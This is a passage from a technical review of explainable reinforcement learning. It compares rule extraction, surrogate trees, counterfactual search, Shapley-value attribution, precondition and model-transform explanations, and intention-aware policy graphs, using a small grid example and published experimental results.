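A higher discount factor makes the bound much looser. At γ = 0.99, 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000, and in the key-and-door task the bound is about 19,800 times ε. Returns in this task lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is *vacuous* (it rules nothing out) unless disagreements make up less than about one in 10,000 of the agent's weighted visits.

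The *advantage-gap certificate* replaces the maximum with the actual size of the advantage at each disagreement:

|difference in return| ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ d(s) |A(s, agent's action in s)|

For the column rule this gives 0.05 × 1.81 / 0.1 = 0.905, which is exactly the loss. For the surrogate that moves down at the start, it gives 0. The certificate is exact whenever the advantages all have the same sign. Otherwise, gains and losses partly cancel in the true difference but not in the certificate, so the certificate is too high.

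The table gives typical results for the key-and-door programs, compared with the teachers' greedy policies.

| Program | Weighted disagreement | Simple bound | Certificate | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fully trained teachers | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From early-stopped teachers, before expansion | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| From early-stopped teachers, after expansion | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

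For the fully trained teachers, the certificate was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the simple bound. The differences in the first and last rows are gains, since the programs in those rows earn more reward than the policies they came from.

Calculating the certificate requires the environment's exact rewards and transitions. Anyone who has these can also calculate both returns and subtract one from the other, as Garrido-Merchán does, so the certificate adds little as a measure of the total loss. It is more useful for showing which disagreements reduce the return, as at (2,1), and which are harmless, as at the start.

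### Relations, coordinates and physical measurements

Garrido-Merchán used DoorKey, a second key-and-door task, to test whether extracted rules would work on grids of other sizes. The fifteen PPO teachers trained only on 8×8 grids, and Garrido-Merchán fitted a Prolog program and four trees to each. Two trees used the same relational features as the program, such as whether the agent is facing the key, and two used the row and column of each object. In each pair, CART produced one tree and an adapted version of VIPER produced the other. The programs and trees then ran on 6×6 and 16×16 grids without further training.

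| Policy | Typical size | Return on 6×6 | Return on 8×8 | Return on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO teacher | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog program | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART, relational | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relational | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

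The coordinate trees failed completely on the new sizes, for the same reason that the column rule fails on a 4×4 grid. The relational trees did as well as the Prolog program, so the improvement came from the features, not Prolog. Much of the ability to handle new sizes comes from the shortest-path predicate, because it searches for the route again on each grid.

Cart-pole has four physical measurements and no objects to relate, so the clauses become simple thresholds on these numbers. Garrido-Merchán divided each measurement into 2 to 12 ranges and compared the resulting lists of clauses with trees. Averaged over these settings, the lists scored about 78 points below CART and 76 below VIPER, and they did worse for all fifteen teachers. The best lists had a return of 480, close to the teachers' 490, but needed about 120 clauses.

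According to the paper, the trees did better because a tree can share one test among many leaves, whereas a list must repeat it in every clause. The trees also had the advantage of choosing their own thresholds, but giving the lists better thresholds did not close the gap.

A theorem helps explain why such lists grow long. A threshold on one measurement cuts the state space parallel to an axis, so the rules have to follow a diagonal boundary between actions in small steps, like a staircase. Doubling the number of ranges per measurement halves the best achievable error but multiplies the number of steps by 2^(d−1) for d measurements, a factor of 8 for cart-pole and 128 for LunarLander, which has eight measurements. The lists in the experiments grew more slowly than this, but in LunarLander even the longest, with about 300 clauses, performed much worse than the teacher.

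### Measuring a set of rules

Garrido-Merchán's exact calculations require a complete model of the environment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use only logged states and actions, and predicates they define for each task. Inductive logic programming searches for rules that fit a set of examples. For each example here, the rules should give only the action the agent took, and the search is biased towards the shortest rule set that does this.

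Veronese and colleagues illustrate the method with a DQN that drives through a road intersection. Their main experiments use two multi-agent tasks, with all agents trained using a multi-agent version of PPO. In one task, two agents deliver shelves in a warehouse, and in the other, two defenders try to keep an adversary away from a landmark. They extract rules at many points during training and calculate four measures.

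The *activation rate* is the share of the agent's choices for which the rules produce the same action. For the warehouse agents, it rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training, with the largest increase for loading a shelf. Even the final rules missed most of the agents' choices. The measure also does not penalize extra actions. The rules can produce several actions in the same state, and a set that always produced every action would score 100%.

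*Feature coverage* is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given feature. In the tree for the 3×3 grid, it would be 100% for the column and 0% for the row. In the warehouse, coverage of the position of shelves ready for delivery rose during training, while coverage of the delivery point fell from 25% to 20%. When the researchers scrambled the values in the conditions about shelves, the activation rate fell sharply. Scrambling the values in the conditions about the other agent had much less effect.

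*Syntactic distance* compares the wording of two rule sets. For each action, it is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct rules that appear in both sets. *Semantic distance* makes the same comparison for the actions that the rules produce in given states. On the 3×3 grid, the rules "down if the column is 3" and "down if an edge is to the right" have a syntactic distance of 1 because they are worded differently, but a semantic distance of 0 because they produce the same action in the same states.

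The two warehouse agents show why both distances are useful. The syntactic distance between their rules barely fell during training, but the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right, so the agents came to behave more alike even though their extracted rules stayed different. By contrast, the semantic distance between the two defenders ended up almost as large as their distance from the adversary, probably because each guarded a different landmark.

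### Does a surrogate explain the agent or only itself?

Rules that define a surrogate may not be true of the agent. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) raise this problem about their own results in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*. They extracted rules from agents in Wumpus World, a 4×4 grid in which the agent must find gold and carry it out while avoiding pits and a monster called the Wumpus. The agent can't see these dangers from a distance, but it senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the Wumpus.

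The researchers compared three DQNs with an agent whose logical rules they wrote by hand. One DQN had a standard reward, the second had larger rewards for exploring, and the third also had a memory of what it had sensed in each cell. The researchers fitted a tree to each agent's recorded choices and turned every path through each tree into a rule. Two rules counted as a match if they shared at least 60% of their conditions.

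| Agent | Games won | Extracted rules | Rules matching the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 31.5% | 12 | 4 |
| Exploring DQN | 38.0% | 12 | 5 |
| DQN with memory | 45.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 9 | – |

Some of the rules are easy to recognise, such as picking up the gold when it glitters, but others point to odd behaviour. After bumping into a wall, the standard DQN turned in only 83 of 2,030 recorded cases and otherwise pushed forward again. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that it had learned to take the small penalty for a bump rather than risk turning towards a pit.

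But each tree predicted only about 70% of its agent's choices. Pawlicki and colleagues warn that the agent may never follow some of the extracted rules, and that the rules may omit patterns it uses often. The number of rules also varied. In another experiment on 4×4 grids, the same method produced 7 rules for the logic agent and 15 for the DQN with memory.

The logic agent's real rules are known, so the fitted tree can be checked against them directly. The agent remembers what it sensed in earlier cells, works out which unvisited cells are safe, and shoots when it is certain where the Wumpus is. The fitted tree received only the agent's current observations. Its nine rules include turning when there is a breeze and moving forward when nothing seems wrong, but none involves shooting. Someone who read only these rules would conclude that the agent reacts to the current cell and has no memory.

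Measuring fidelity answers part of the objection. If a check of every state finds no disagreement, the surrogate and the agent's greedy policy are the same function, so any statement about which action the surrogate takes is also true of the agent. If there are a few disagreements, the researcher can list them. A single percentage is much less informative. In cart-pole, one of Garrido-Merchán's nine-clause lists agreed with the network in about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210, compared with the teachers' 490, because its small errors accumulated.

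A certificate limits how far apart the surrogate's return and the agent's can be, but it doesn't show that they behave the same way. In the 3×3 grid, a surrogate that takes the left route has a certificate of 0, yet it is wrong about where the agent goes first. After expansion, the programs from Garrido-Merchán's early-stopped teachers matched the teachers' choices only about 71% of the time, so the paper describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful copy.

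Neither reply shows how the agent chooses its actions, since different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. A surrogate with high fidelity over a full census of states is therefore good evidence of what the agent will do, but only weak evidence of how it chooses those actions.

The objection matters much less if the surrogate replaces the agent. Bastani and colleagues' proof about toy Pong applies to the extracted tree, so it is useful to someone who runs the tree. It doesn't cover the original network, however well the two agree in tests.

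## Changing the state or the action to see what matters

Several methods test what affects an agent's behaviour by putting the agent in a slightly different state, forcing it to take another action, or retraining it in a changed environment. These interventions can lead to different explanations of the same action. In the Mario example, nobody changed the sky to test whether it affected the agent's behaviour.

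### The nearest state with a different action

STACHE, the program by Elashkin and Grumberg, queries a policy in states it selects. It explains a single action with two sets of states. The *robustness region* contains the surrounding states in which the agent takes the same action, and the *minimal counterfactuals* are the closest states in which the agent takes a different action.

To define "closest", the user first describes each state by a list of *factors*. A factor is either numerical, like a row, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states is

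d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1. A state belongs to the region only if a chain of neighbours connects it to the original state and the agent takes the same action in every state along the chain.

STACHE finds both sets with a breadth-first search that moves outwards from the original state one step at a time. It queries the agent's action in each state it reaches. If the action is the same as in the original state, the search adds the state to the region and its neighbours to the queue. If the action differs, the state is a counterfactual and the search does not continue from it.

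To explain why the agent moves right at (1,2) in the 3×3 grid, we use the row and column as factors and leave out the pit and the goal, because the agent never acts there. The neighbours of (1,2) are (1,1), where the agent also moves right, and (1,3), where it moves down. The only new neighbour of (1,1) is (2,1), where the agent moves down, so the search ends after four queries. The region is {(1,1), (1,2)}, and the nearest counterfactual is (1,3), so the agent would have moved down if it had been one column further right. The agent also moves right at (3,1) and (3,2), but these states are outside the region because no chain connects them to (1,2).

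This method queries the agent directly, so it has no surrogate that might be wrong. The number of queries grows with the size of the region, which can be very large in a complex task. A shorter version stops once it has found every counterfactual at the smallest distance.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on DQNs at three stages of training in Taxi, where the factors were the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. In another, it has to drive to the passenger.

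| Stage of training | Action in the pickup state | Region | Action in the driving state | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | North, into a wall | 9 states | – | – |
| Halfway | Pick up | 3 states | North (wrong) | 1 state |
| Finished | Pick up | 3 states | South | 125 states |

The untrained agent's region contained seemingly unrelated states. The two trained agents' pickup regions contained only states that differed in destination, which doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. Moving the taxi or the passenger made the agents drive north or south. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that require precision and enlarges the regions for driving moves.

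That is a broad conclusion to draw from two states, and the size of a region also depends on the map. In the standard Taxi map, a wall blocks the way east from the cell in the driving example, so south is a good first move towards three of the four landmarks. An agent that always drove north would have a region of all 500 states. In the 3×3 grid, the agent's move down at (2,1) is optimal, but the region of (2,1) is a single cell because the agent moves right in the cells above and below it.

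The same problem affects the results from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, where a PPO agent had to cross an empty room. The region for its forward move contained 16 states when computed from one state and only 2 from another. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle and say the agent lacks confidence there. But a query returns only the agent's action, not its confidence, and a different action one cell away is a fault only if it is wrong in that cell. The counterfactuals are better evidence, because some showed that the agent would turn into a wall if it faced another way, which its ordinary test scores had not revealed.

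### States that never occur

The four factors in Taxi allow 500 combinations, but only 404 can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their destination while the taxi is somewhere else. The agent has never trained on these states, so its actions there may be arbitrary. STACHE includes them to test the policy in situations that ordinary episodes don't produce.

States in which the agent never has to act can change the explanation. The pickup region contains three of the four possible destinations. The fourth is the passenger's current location, so the episode would already be over in a state with that destination. Unless the search skipped that state, it counts as a minimal counterfactual.

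The effect is larger in the 3×3 grid. Suppose we include the pit and the goal, and the agent picks "right" in both because all its Q-values there are 0 and "right" is first in its list of actions. The pit then connects (1,2) to the bottom row, and the region grows from two cells to six. Leaving states out is also risky, because the proof that the search finds the nearest counterfactual assumes an unbroken chain of states leading to it, and a gap could make the search miss one.

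The user's choice of factors matters just as much. If we treat the row as a category, rows 1 and 3 become neighbours, and the region of (1,2) contains all four cells in which the agent moves right. If the factors are "pit to the right" and "edge to the right", both are false at (1,2), and making either one true changes the move to down. All three versions describe the same agent correctly, but the last is the most informative because each counterfactual suggests a reason for the change.

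RACCER, another method, avoids impossible states by considering only those the agent can reach by acting, which requires a simulator. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested RACCER on a PPO agent that moves bikes between five hire stations. They compared it with a neural network trained on recorded states to generate counterfactual ones. Of the network's states, 18% broke basic constraints, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold, but none of RACCER's did. However, RACCER took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, depending on the version, while the network took less than a millisecond after about 16 hours of training.

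One version of RACCER looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now. If we go back one step from (1,2), the only such change is for the agent to move down from the start to (2,1), where it would move down again. STACHE's counterfactual, (1,3), is the next cell on the agent's usual route.

### Giving each feature a share of the credit

A counterfactual shows that a feature can change the action, but not how much each feature contributes. *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties can form a majority. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one third, despite the difference in seats.

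To calculate a Shapley value, we add the players one at a time, note how much each changes the result when it joins, and average over every possible order. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* applies this to agents, with the features of a state as the players. For a state with a row and a column, there are two orders, and the column's contribution is

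½ [ v(row and column) − v(row) ] + ½ [ v(column) − v(nothing) ].

Here v is the result when the agent has only the features in brackets. To explain *behaviour*, the method sets v to the probability that the agent takes a given action. The policy isn't defined for a state with missing features, so the method averages the action probabilities over the states the agent visits that match the known features. On the top route, the agent visits three cells in row 1 and moves right in two of them, so v(row) for moving right from one of these cells is 2/3.

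When we explain an *outcome*, v is the expected return. The agent acts on partial knowledge whenever it is in the state we are explaining, and follows its usual policy everywhere else. The table gives both calculations for two cells of the 3×3 grid.

| Known features | Start: chance of moving right | Start: return | (1,2): chance of moving right | (1,2): return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.5 | −0.095 |
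| Row | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.667 | 0.207 |
| Column | 1 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Both | 1 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.81 |
| **Row's contribution** | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.151 |
| **Column's contribution** | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.754 |

The two cells have the same explanations of behaviour but different explanations of outcome. At (1,2), an agent that doesn't know its column may move down into the pit. At the start, the column strongly influences the agent's direction but contributes nothing to the return, because both routes are worth 0.729. So this method reveals the tie at the start, which the Q-value gap in HIGHLIGHTS did not show.

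A feature can also make a wrong action more likely. In one of the framework's examples, an agent circles a 2×2 grid clockwise, and each cell has a number and a colour. Cells 3 and 4 are both green. In cell 3, where the agent moves north, the number contributes 0.625 to that move and the colour 0.125. The colour also contributes 0.125 to moving west, which is wrong in cell 3 but right in cell 4.

Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit that satisfies certain conditions. For example, the contributions must add up to the total change, and features with the same effect must get the same credit. But these conditions don't determine what the agent would do without a feature, and the contributions depend heavily on what we assume it would do. For instance, an agent that follows the column rule and ignores the row takes the same actions on the top route, so its row also gets a contribution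 of 0.083. The row gets credit because it carries information about the action, even though the agent doesn't use it.

We can instead keep the known features and draw the others at random from visited states. An unused feature then always gets 0. But if we keep column 2 and draw a row at random, we sometimes get row 2 and have to query the agent in the pit.

Explaining an agent's outcomes also differs from explaining predictions of those outcomes. Against a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses, a perfect agent always draws, so its expected return is 0 in every position and no square contributes to the prediction. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, those marks contribute most to the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for an agent's value estimates. Their results explain the estimates, but a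 reader could easily mistake them for explanations of behaviour.

Averaging these contributions doesn't produce a global explanation, because in this framework each feature's average contribution to behaviour, over all the states the agent visits, is provably 0. In the 3×3 grid, for example, the column makes moving right more likely in the first two cells of the top route and less likely in the last two, by the same total amount.

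### Approximating Shapley values

The exact calculation needs a value of v for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Minesweeper on a 4×4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the practical limit.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network receives states with some features blanked out and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same once features are missing, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states, which is the v that the method needs. A second network learns to output the contributions of all the features at once. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates returns.

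They tested this on a DQN that plays a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network. This still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, more than the row's contribution of 0.083 in the 3×3 grid, so small contributions may be unreliable. In another version, the second network learned directly from sampled states, without the first. This halved the training time and avoided passing on the first network's errors.

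The method also ran on much larger versions of Mastermind, which had 24 to 36 features. The largest had at least 280 billion states. Training took about the same number of updates for each version. Nobody can calculate the exact values for games this large, so the results show that training converges but not that the explanations are correct. In one example, the agent's recent guesses contributed most to its next guess, and a redundant first guess contributed almost nothing. That makes sense for Mastermind, but Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether such explanations help people.

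### Forcing another action

Clifford and colleagues forced an agent off its path to see what it would lose. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' method, Experiential Explanations, does the same in a simulator when someone asks why the agent didn't go another way. It compares the forced path with the agent's own and identifies the sources of reward that differ between them.

The comparison relies on *influence predictors*, one for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each predictor learns in almost the same way as a Q-learner:

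U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and rewards from all other sources count as 0. Because the predictor uses the reward's absolute value, U_c measures how strongly the source affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. The program averages each predictor's highest value over the states on each path and mentions a source only if the averages differ.

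With γ = 0.9, the goal predictor in the 3×3 grid gives the converged state values from the Q-table. The pit predictor gives 1 for the four cells beside the pit and 0.9 for the other three. When someone asks why the agent didn't move down at the start, the program correctly finds no difference between the two routes, because both average 0.86 for the goal and 0.95 for the pit.

The result is less convincing if someone asks why the agent didn't move down at (1,2). The pit's average influence is 0.97 on the agent's path and 1 on the path that falls into the pit. The two are close because a predictor's highest value assumes that the agent heads straight for the source, even when the agent is walking safely past the pit.

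The predictors have to learn from the same experience as the agent. Suppose an agent trained only on the top route and never fell into the pit. Its pit predictor would stay at 0, which is correct, because the pit had no effect on what the agent learned. A predictor trained later on new episodes could learn to predict the pit, and the explanation would then wrongly include the pit as a reason for the agent's moves. The method works with many learning algorithms, but it can't explain a finished agent without its training record.

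Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the predictors by adding the positive influences, subtracting the negative ones, and choosing the action with the highest total. In MiniGrid, this matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and above 90% at higher thresholds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, they used 15 predictors, whose combined values were within about 3% of the agent's own value estimates.

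In the MiniGrid study with 81 people, some explanations identified the source of the reward or penalty. One group saw a heat map of the agent's value for each cell.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Found it useful | Used its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% | 71% |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% | 28% |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% | 21% |
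| Right answer only | 11 of 20 (55%) | – | – |

The last column comes from participants' written reasons for their predictions. People who saw Q-values or heat maps often ignored them and relied on what the agent had done before. The only significant difference in prediction was between experiential explanations and the right answer alone. People rated experiential explanations as significantly more satisfying and complete than heat maps, but not significantly more so than Q-values. Experiential explanations had the highest average rating on every quality except trust.

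The task suited this type of explanation because participants needed to find out which object was dangerous, and the explanation contained that information. The wording may also mislead people about the agent. A typical explanation describes one direction as one that "feels safer", but this phrase comes from a template the researchers wrote to turn the numbers into sentences.

### "Why not this plan?"

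A person may want to propose a whole alternative plan, and may describe the task in different terms from the agent. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) let the user supply the plan and a list of concepts, such as "skull on the left". They train a classifier to recognise each concept in the agent's states, then run the user's plan in a simulator. If the plan fails, their program looks for a missing *precondition*, something that must be true for an action to work. If the plan works but has a higher cost than the agent's, the program looks for the concepts that raise its cost.

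Suppose someone asks why the agent in the 3×3 grid didn't move down at (1,2), and we count entering the pit as a failure. The program starts with every concept that is false at (1,2), such as "in column 3", "edge to the right" and "no pit below". It then samples nearby states where moving down works, and rejects any concept that is false in one of them. Moving down works at (1,1), which is not in column 3 and has no edge to the right, so only "no pit below" remains. The answer is that moving down requires that there is no pit below.

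If the user hadn't supplied that concept, the list would be empty, and the program would report that it needs more concepts. If the program had sampled only (1,3) and (2,3), all three concepts would have stayed on the list. The program therefore calculates a probability for each explanation, which also allows for classifier errors.

The method identified the correct reason in every test on Sokoban and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its confidence was lowest, at 0.51, for a concept that is true in most states of the game, because it would usually be true whether or not the action required it. Even then, the method had ruled out every other candidate after about 100 samples.

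In a user study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition over one that only pointed out the failed action. For plans that cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation that named the cause over a list of the costs.

Another test used a version of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 people who received precondition explanations after a mistake finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw saliency maps. The maps highlighted the switch but didn't show that it had to be on. The study shows that people learn a rule faster when they are told it, but it didn't test whether they understood an agent better.

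These explanations are about the task, and they assume that the agent's plan is sound. If an agent chose its route because of badly trained Q-values, the program could still give a true reason for rejecting the user's plan, but that reason would not explain the agent's choice. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that if the user's plan is at least as good, the agent could switch to it. The agent would do this if a user proposed the left route in the 3×3 grid.

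### Changing the environment and training again

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, look for the smallest change to the environment that would make a newly trained agent do what an observer expects. In their example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes to a fuel station first. The program removes the walls and trains the taxi again, but it still goes for fuel. When the program removes the need for fuel, the newly trained taxi drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the observer may not have known that the taxi needed fuel.

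Each change is called a *transform*. A transform can remove a precondition, ignore one of an action's effects, or make a random action always have its most likely result. The program tries single transforms first, then combinations, and looks for the solution with the fewest transforms.

This method and the precondition method can give different explanations for the same move. Suppose an observer expects the agent to move down at (1,2), and we remove the pit and retrain the agent. Right and down now both have a Q-value of 0.81, and the agent breaks the tie by moving right, as before. Removing the pit doesn't produce the expected move, so the pit isn't an explanation under this method, though it is under the precondition method. Both results are correct, because the pit makes moving down a bad choice, but the agent would have moved right even without it. At (2,1), where the original agent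 moves down, removing the pit creates the same tie and the retrained agent moves right, so the pit does explain why the original agent didn't move right.

Retraining requires the original learning algorithm, so black-box access is not enough. It also produces a new agent, which may differ from the old one by chance, especially where two actions have nearly equal values. Retraining after adding a wall to the grid shows what the algorithm would have produced there. To learn what the existing policy does in the changed grid, we have to add the wall without retraining the agent.

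It is also slow because every combination of changes needs its own training run. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the previous agent's policy and by testing groups of changes together. If removing all the walls makes no difference, the program doesn't test each wall separately. In one task, the search took more than seven times as long without these shortcuts.

The researchers used 12 environments, including Taxi, Sokoban and a frozen lake where the agent can slip, and allowed at most three changes at a time. The single-agent learners included Q-learning, the closely related SARSA, and DQN. For DQN, the fastest version reached at least 84% agreement with the expected policy in every single-agent task. The expected policies came from a planning program that lacked some information about each environment, such as the need for fuel. The researchers therefore knew that missing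 information caused each mismatch, but a real observer might be wrong for other reasons, such as planning badly with the right facts.

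## Inferring what the agent is trying to achieve

Someone who watches the agent cross the 3×3 grid will probably say that it is trying to reach the goal. People explain each other's actions by their purpose too. For example, a cook who is asked why he put a pot on the hob will say that he is making pasta. A research group in Barcelona has found a way to test such guesses against records of an agent's behaviour. The method uses a *policy graph*, a simplified map of what the agent does and where its actions lead.

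### Building a policy graph

A researcher can build a policy graph from logged states, actions and next states, without rewards or Q-values. The researcher chooses some predicates and describes each logged state by which of them are true. States with the same description become one node. The researcher then estimates probabilities from counts. If the agent took an action in 30 of 40 visits to a node, the action's estimated probability there is 0.75. If 24 of those 30 actions led to a second node, the transition has a probability of 0.8 given the action, and the edge between the nodes has a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

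Suppose we log 1,000 greedy episodes in the 3×3 grid and use only the predicate "edge to the right". This predicate is false at (1,1) and (1,2) and true at (1,3) and (2,3), so the graph has two nodes plus the goal. In the first node, the agent always moves right, and half of these moves lead back to the same node. In the second node, it always moves down, and half of these moves reach the goal.

This graph predicts every action correctly but gets the timing wrong. Its next node depends only on the current node and action, not on how long the agent has been there. The graph therefore gives a probability of only 3 in 16 that an episode lasts exactly four moves, although the agent always takes four. Adding the predicate "next to the pit" separates all four cells and corrects the timing. In a larger task, though, every extra predicate can double the number of nodes and leaves fewer observations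 for each.

### From value estimates to observation alone

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, form the nodes automatically. They group logged states by the agent's action, then keep splitting the groups by the feature that makes the most difference to the agent's value estimates. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the size of this difference is

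importance = | average value when 0 − average value when 1 | × √(p₀ p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states with each value. On the top route, the action groups are the same two nodes as before. The cells in the first have values of 0.729 and 0.81, so a feature that separates them has an importance of 0.081 × 0.5, or about 0.04. In the second node the figure is 0.05. Splitting stops when no importance exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves two nodes and one of 0.01 gives four.

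The test task was a production process in which making one item can use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. A graph built from a tenth of the non-terminal states correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. Across tasks with 32 to about a billion states, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. But Topin and Veloso calculated the policies by planning, so the results don't cover agents with badly learned values. Their method also needs the agent's values, which black-box access does not provide.

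*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, a method that adds plain-language labels to the nodes of a policy graph. CAPS clusters at most 500 logged steps and chooses the number of nodes by weighing accuracy against size. The user supplies predicates, such as "on the left slope" for Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Each node's label contains the predicates that are true in a large enough share of its states. Some labels rule out very little. For example, one node for a cart-pole agent covers a cart moving left or right, on the left or in the middle.

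CAPS also shows the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure at each node. The network that predicts failure needs about 100,000 samples, far more than the graph needs. The clustering again uses the agent's value estimates.

Liu and colleagues showed 163 online workers a frame from Mountain Car and asked them to find the matching node and predict the next action. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both right, compared with 16% and 3% for two earlier kinds of graph. The earlier graphs had no text labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better clustering.

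In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues in Barcelona dropped the value estimates and built their graphs purely by counting, as Hayes and Shah had done for robots in 2017. They studied agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it in a dish. The predicates describe what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and the next move towards each item. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps.

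A graph can also act as a surrogate for the agent by sampling actions from the probabilities at the current node. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with a human-like partner scored an average of 108 with that partner. The surrogate scored 0 with the basic predicates but did as well as the agent once the predicates included the partner's location.

### Desires and intentions

In these graphs, a *desire* is the human observer's hypothesis about what the agent wants, not something found in the agent. It consists of a region of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that the agent might want to take there. For the desire to deliver soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is "interact". The agent's *intention*, I_d(s), is the probability that it will fulfil the desire from state s.

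Outside the region, the intention is the average of the intentions in the possible next states:

I_d(s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) I_d(s′), summed over all actions a and next states s′.

If the agent moves to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, and fulfils the desire with probability 0.9 from A and 0.2 from B, its intention is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Inside the region, the probability of taking a_d immediately is added in full, and the weighted sum includes only the other actions.

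The program works backwards from the region and ignores any contribution below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. The formula has no time limit, so without the cutoff, an agent that delivers soup over and over would have an intention close to 1 in almost every state. Ignoring long and improbable paths keeps the score closer to what the agent will do soon, but it also makes the score depend on the cutoff.

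In the 3×3 grid, the agent that still takes a random action 10% of the time has, from the start, an intention of 0.947 to enter the goal and 0.053 to enter the pit. The user sets a *commitment threshold*, C, to avoid explanations based on small probabilities like the second. With C = 0.5, we attribute to the agent the intention to enter the goal but not the pit.

### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

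The graph can then be used to answer three kinds of question. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an Overcooked agent that holds a dish in front of a finished pot.

- **What does it intend to do?** The answer lists every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. Here that is delivering soup, at 0.505.
- **How will it do it?** The program moves repeatedly to the next node with the highest intention. The agent picks up the soup, moves right, moves down and delivers it, and the intention rises to 0.82, 0.89 and 1 along the way.
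- **Why this action?** The program compares the intention before and after. Picking up the soup raises the intention to deliver by 0.08.

The "how" answer is optimistic because it assumes every step goes well. A second version samples random paths and also reports failures. In this example, the agent fails to deliver almost half the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a likely reason in the graph. The partner was near the dishes and might have been fetching one, in which case the agent often let it serve.

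Because of the formula, the "why" answer can't explain the actions of a perfectly predictable agent. In the example with A and B, suppose each results from a different action. The action that leads to A raises the intention by 0.21, and the one that leads to B lowers it by 0.49. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, these changes cancel out. This always happens, because the intention is already an average over what the agent does next. If the agent only ever takes one action in a given state, that action can't raise the intention. The greedy agent in the 3×3 grid, for example, has an intention of 1 in every cell on its route, so none of its moves raises it.

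The graph also can't explain why the agent did *not* do something if the log contains no example of it.

### How much behaviour the desires explain

Two measures describe a set of desires at a given threshold. *Interpretability* is the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention. *Reliability* is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an attributed intention. A higher threshold usually increases reliability but reduces interpretability.

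For the exploring agent in the 3×3 grid, a threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 100% and a reliability of 96% for the desire to enter the goal. Raising the threshold to 0.96 excludes the start and the two cells next to it, where the intention is 0.947. Interpretability falls to 49% and reliability rises only to 97%.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three kinds of desire in Overcooked: putting the first onion in a pot, adding more onions, and delivering soup. With a threshold of 0.5, the results varied widely:

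| Agent | Interpretability | Reliability |
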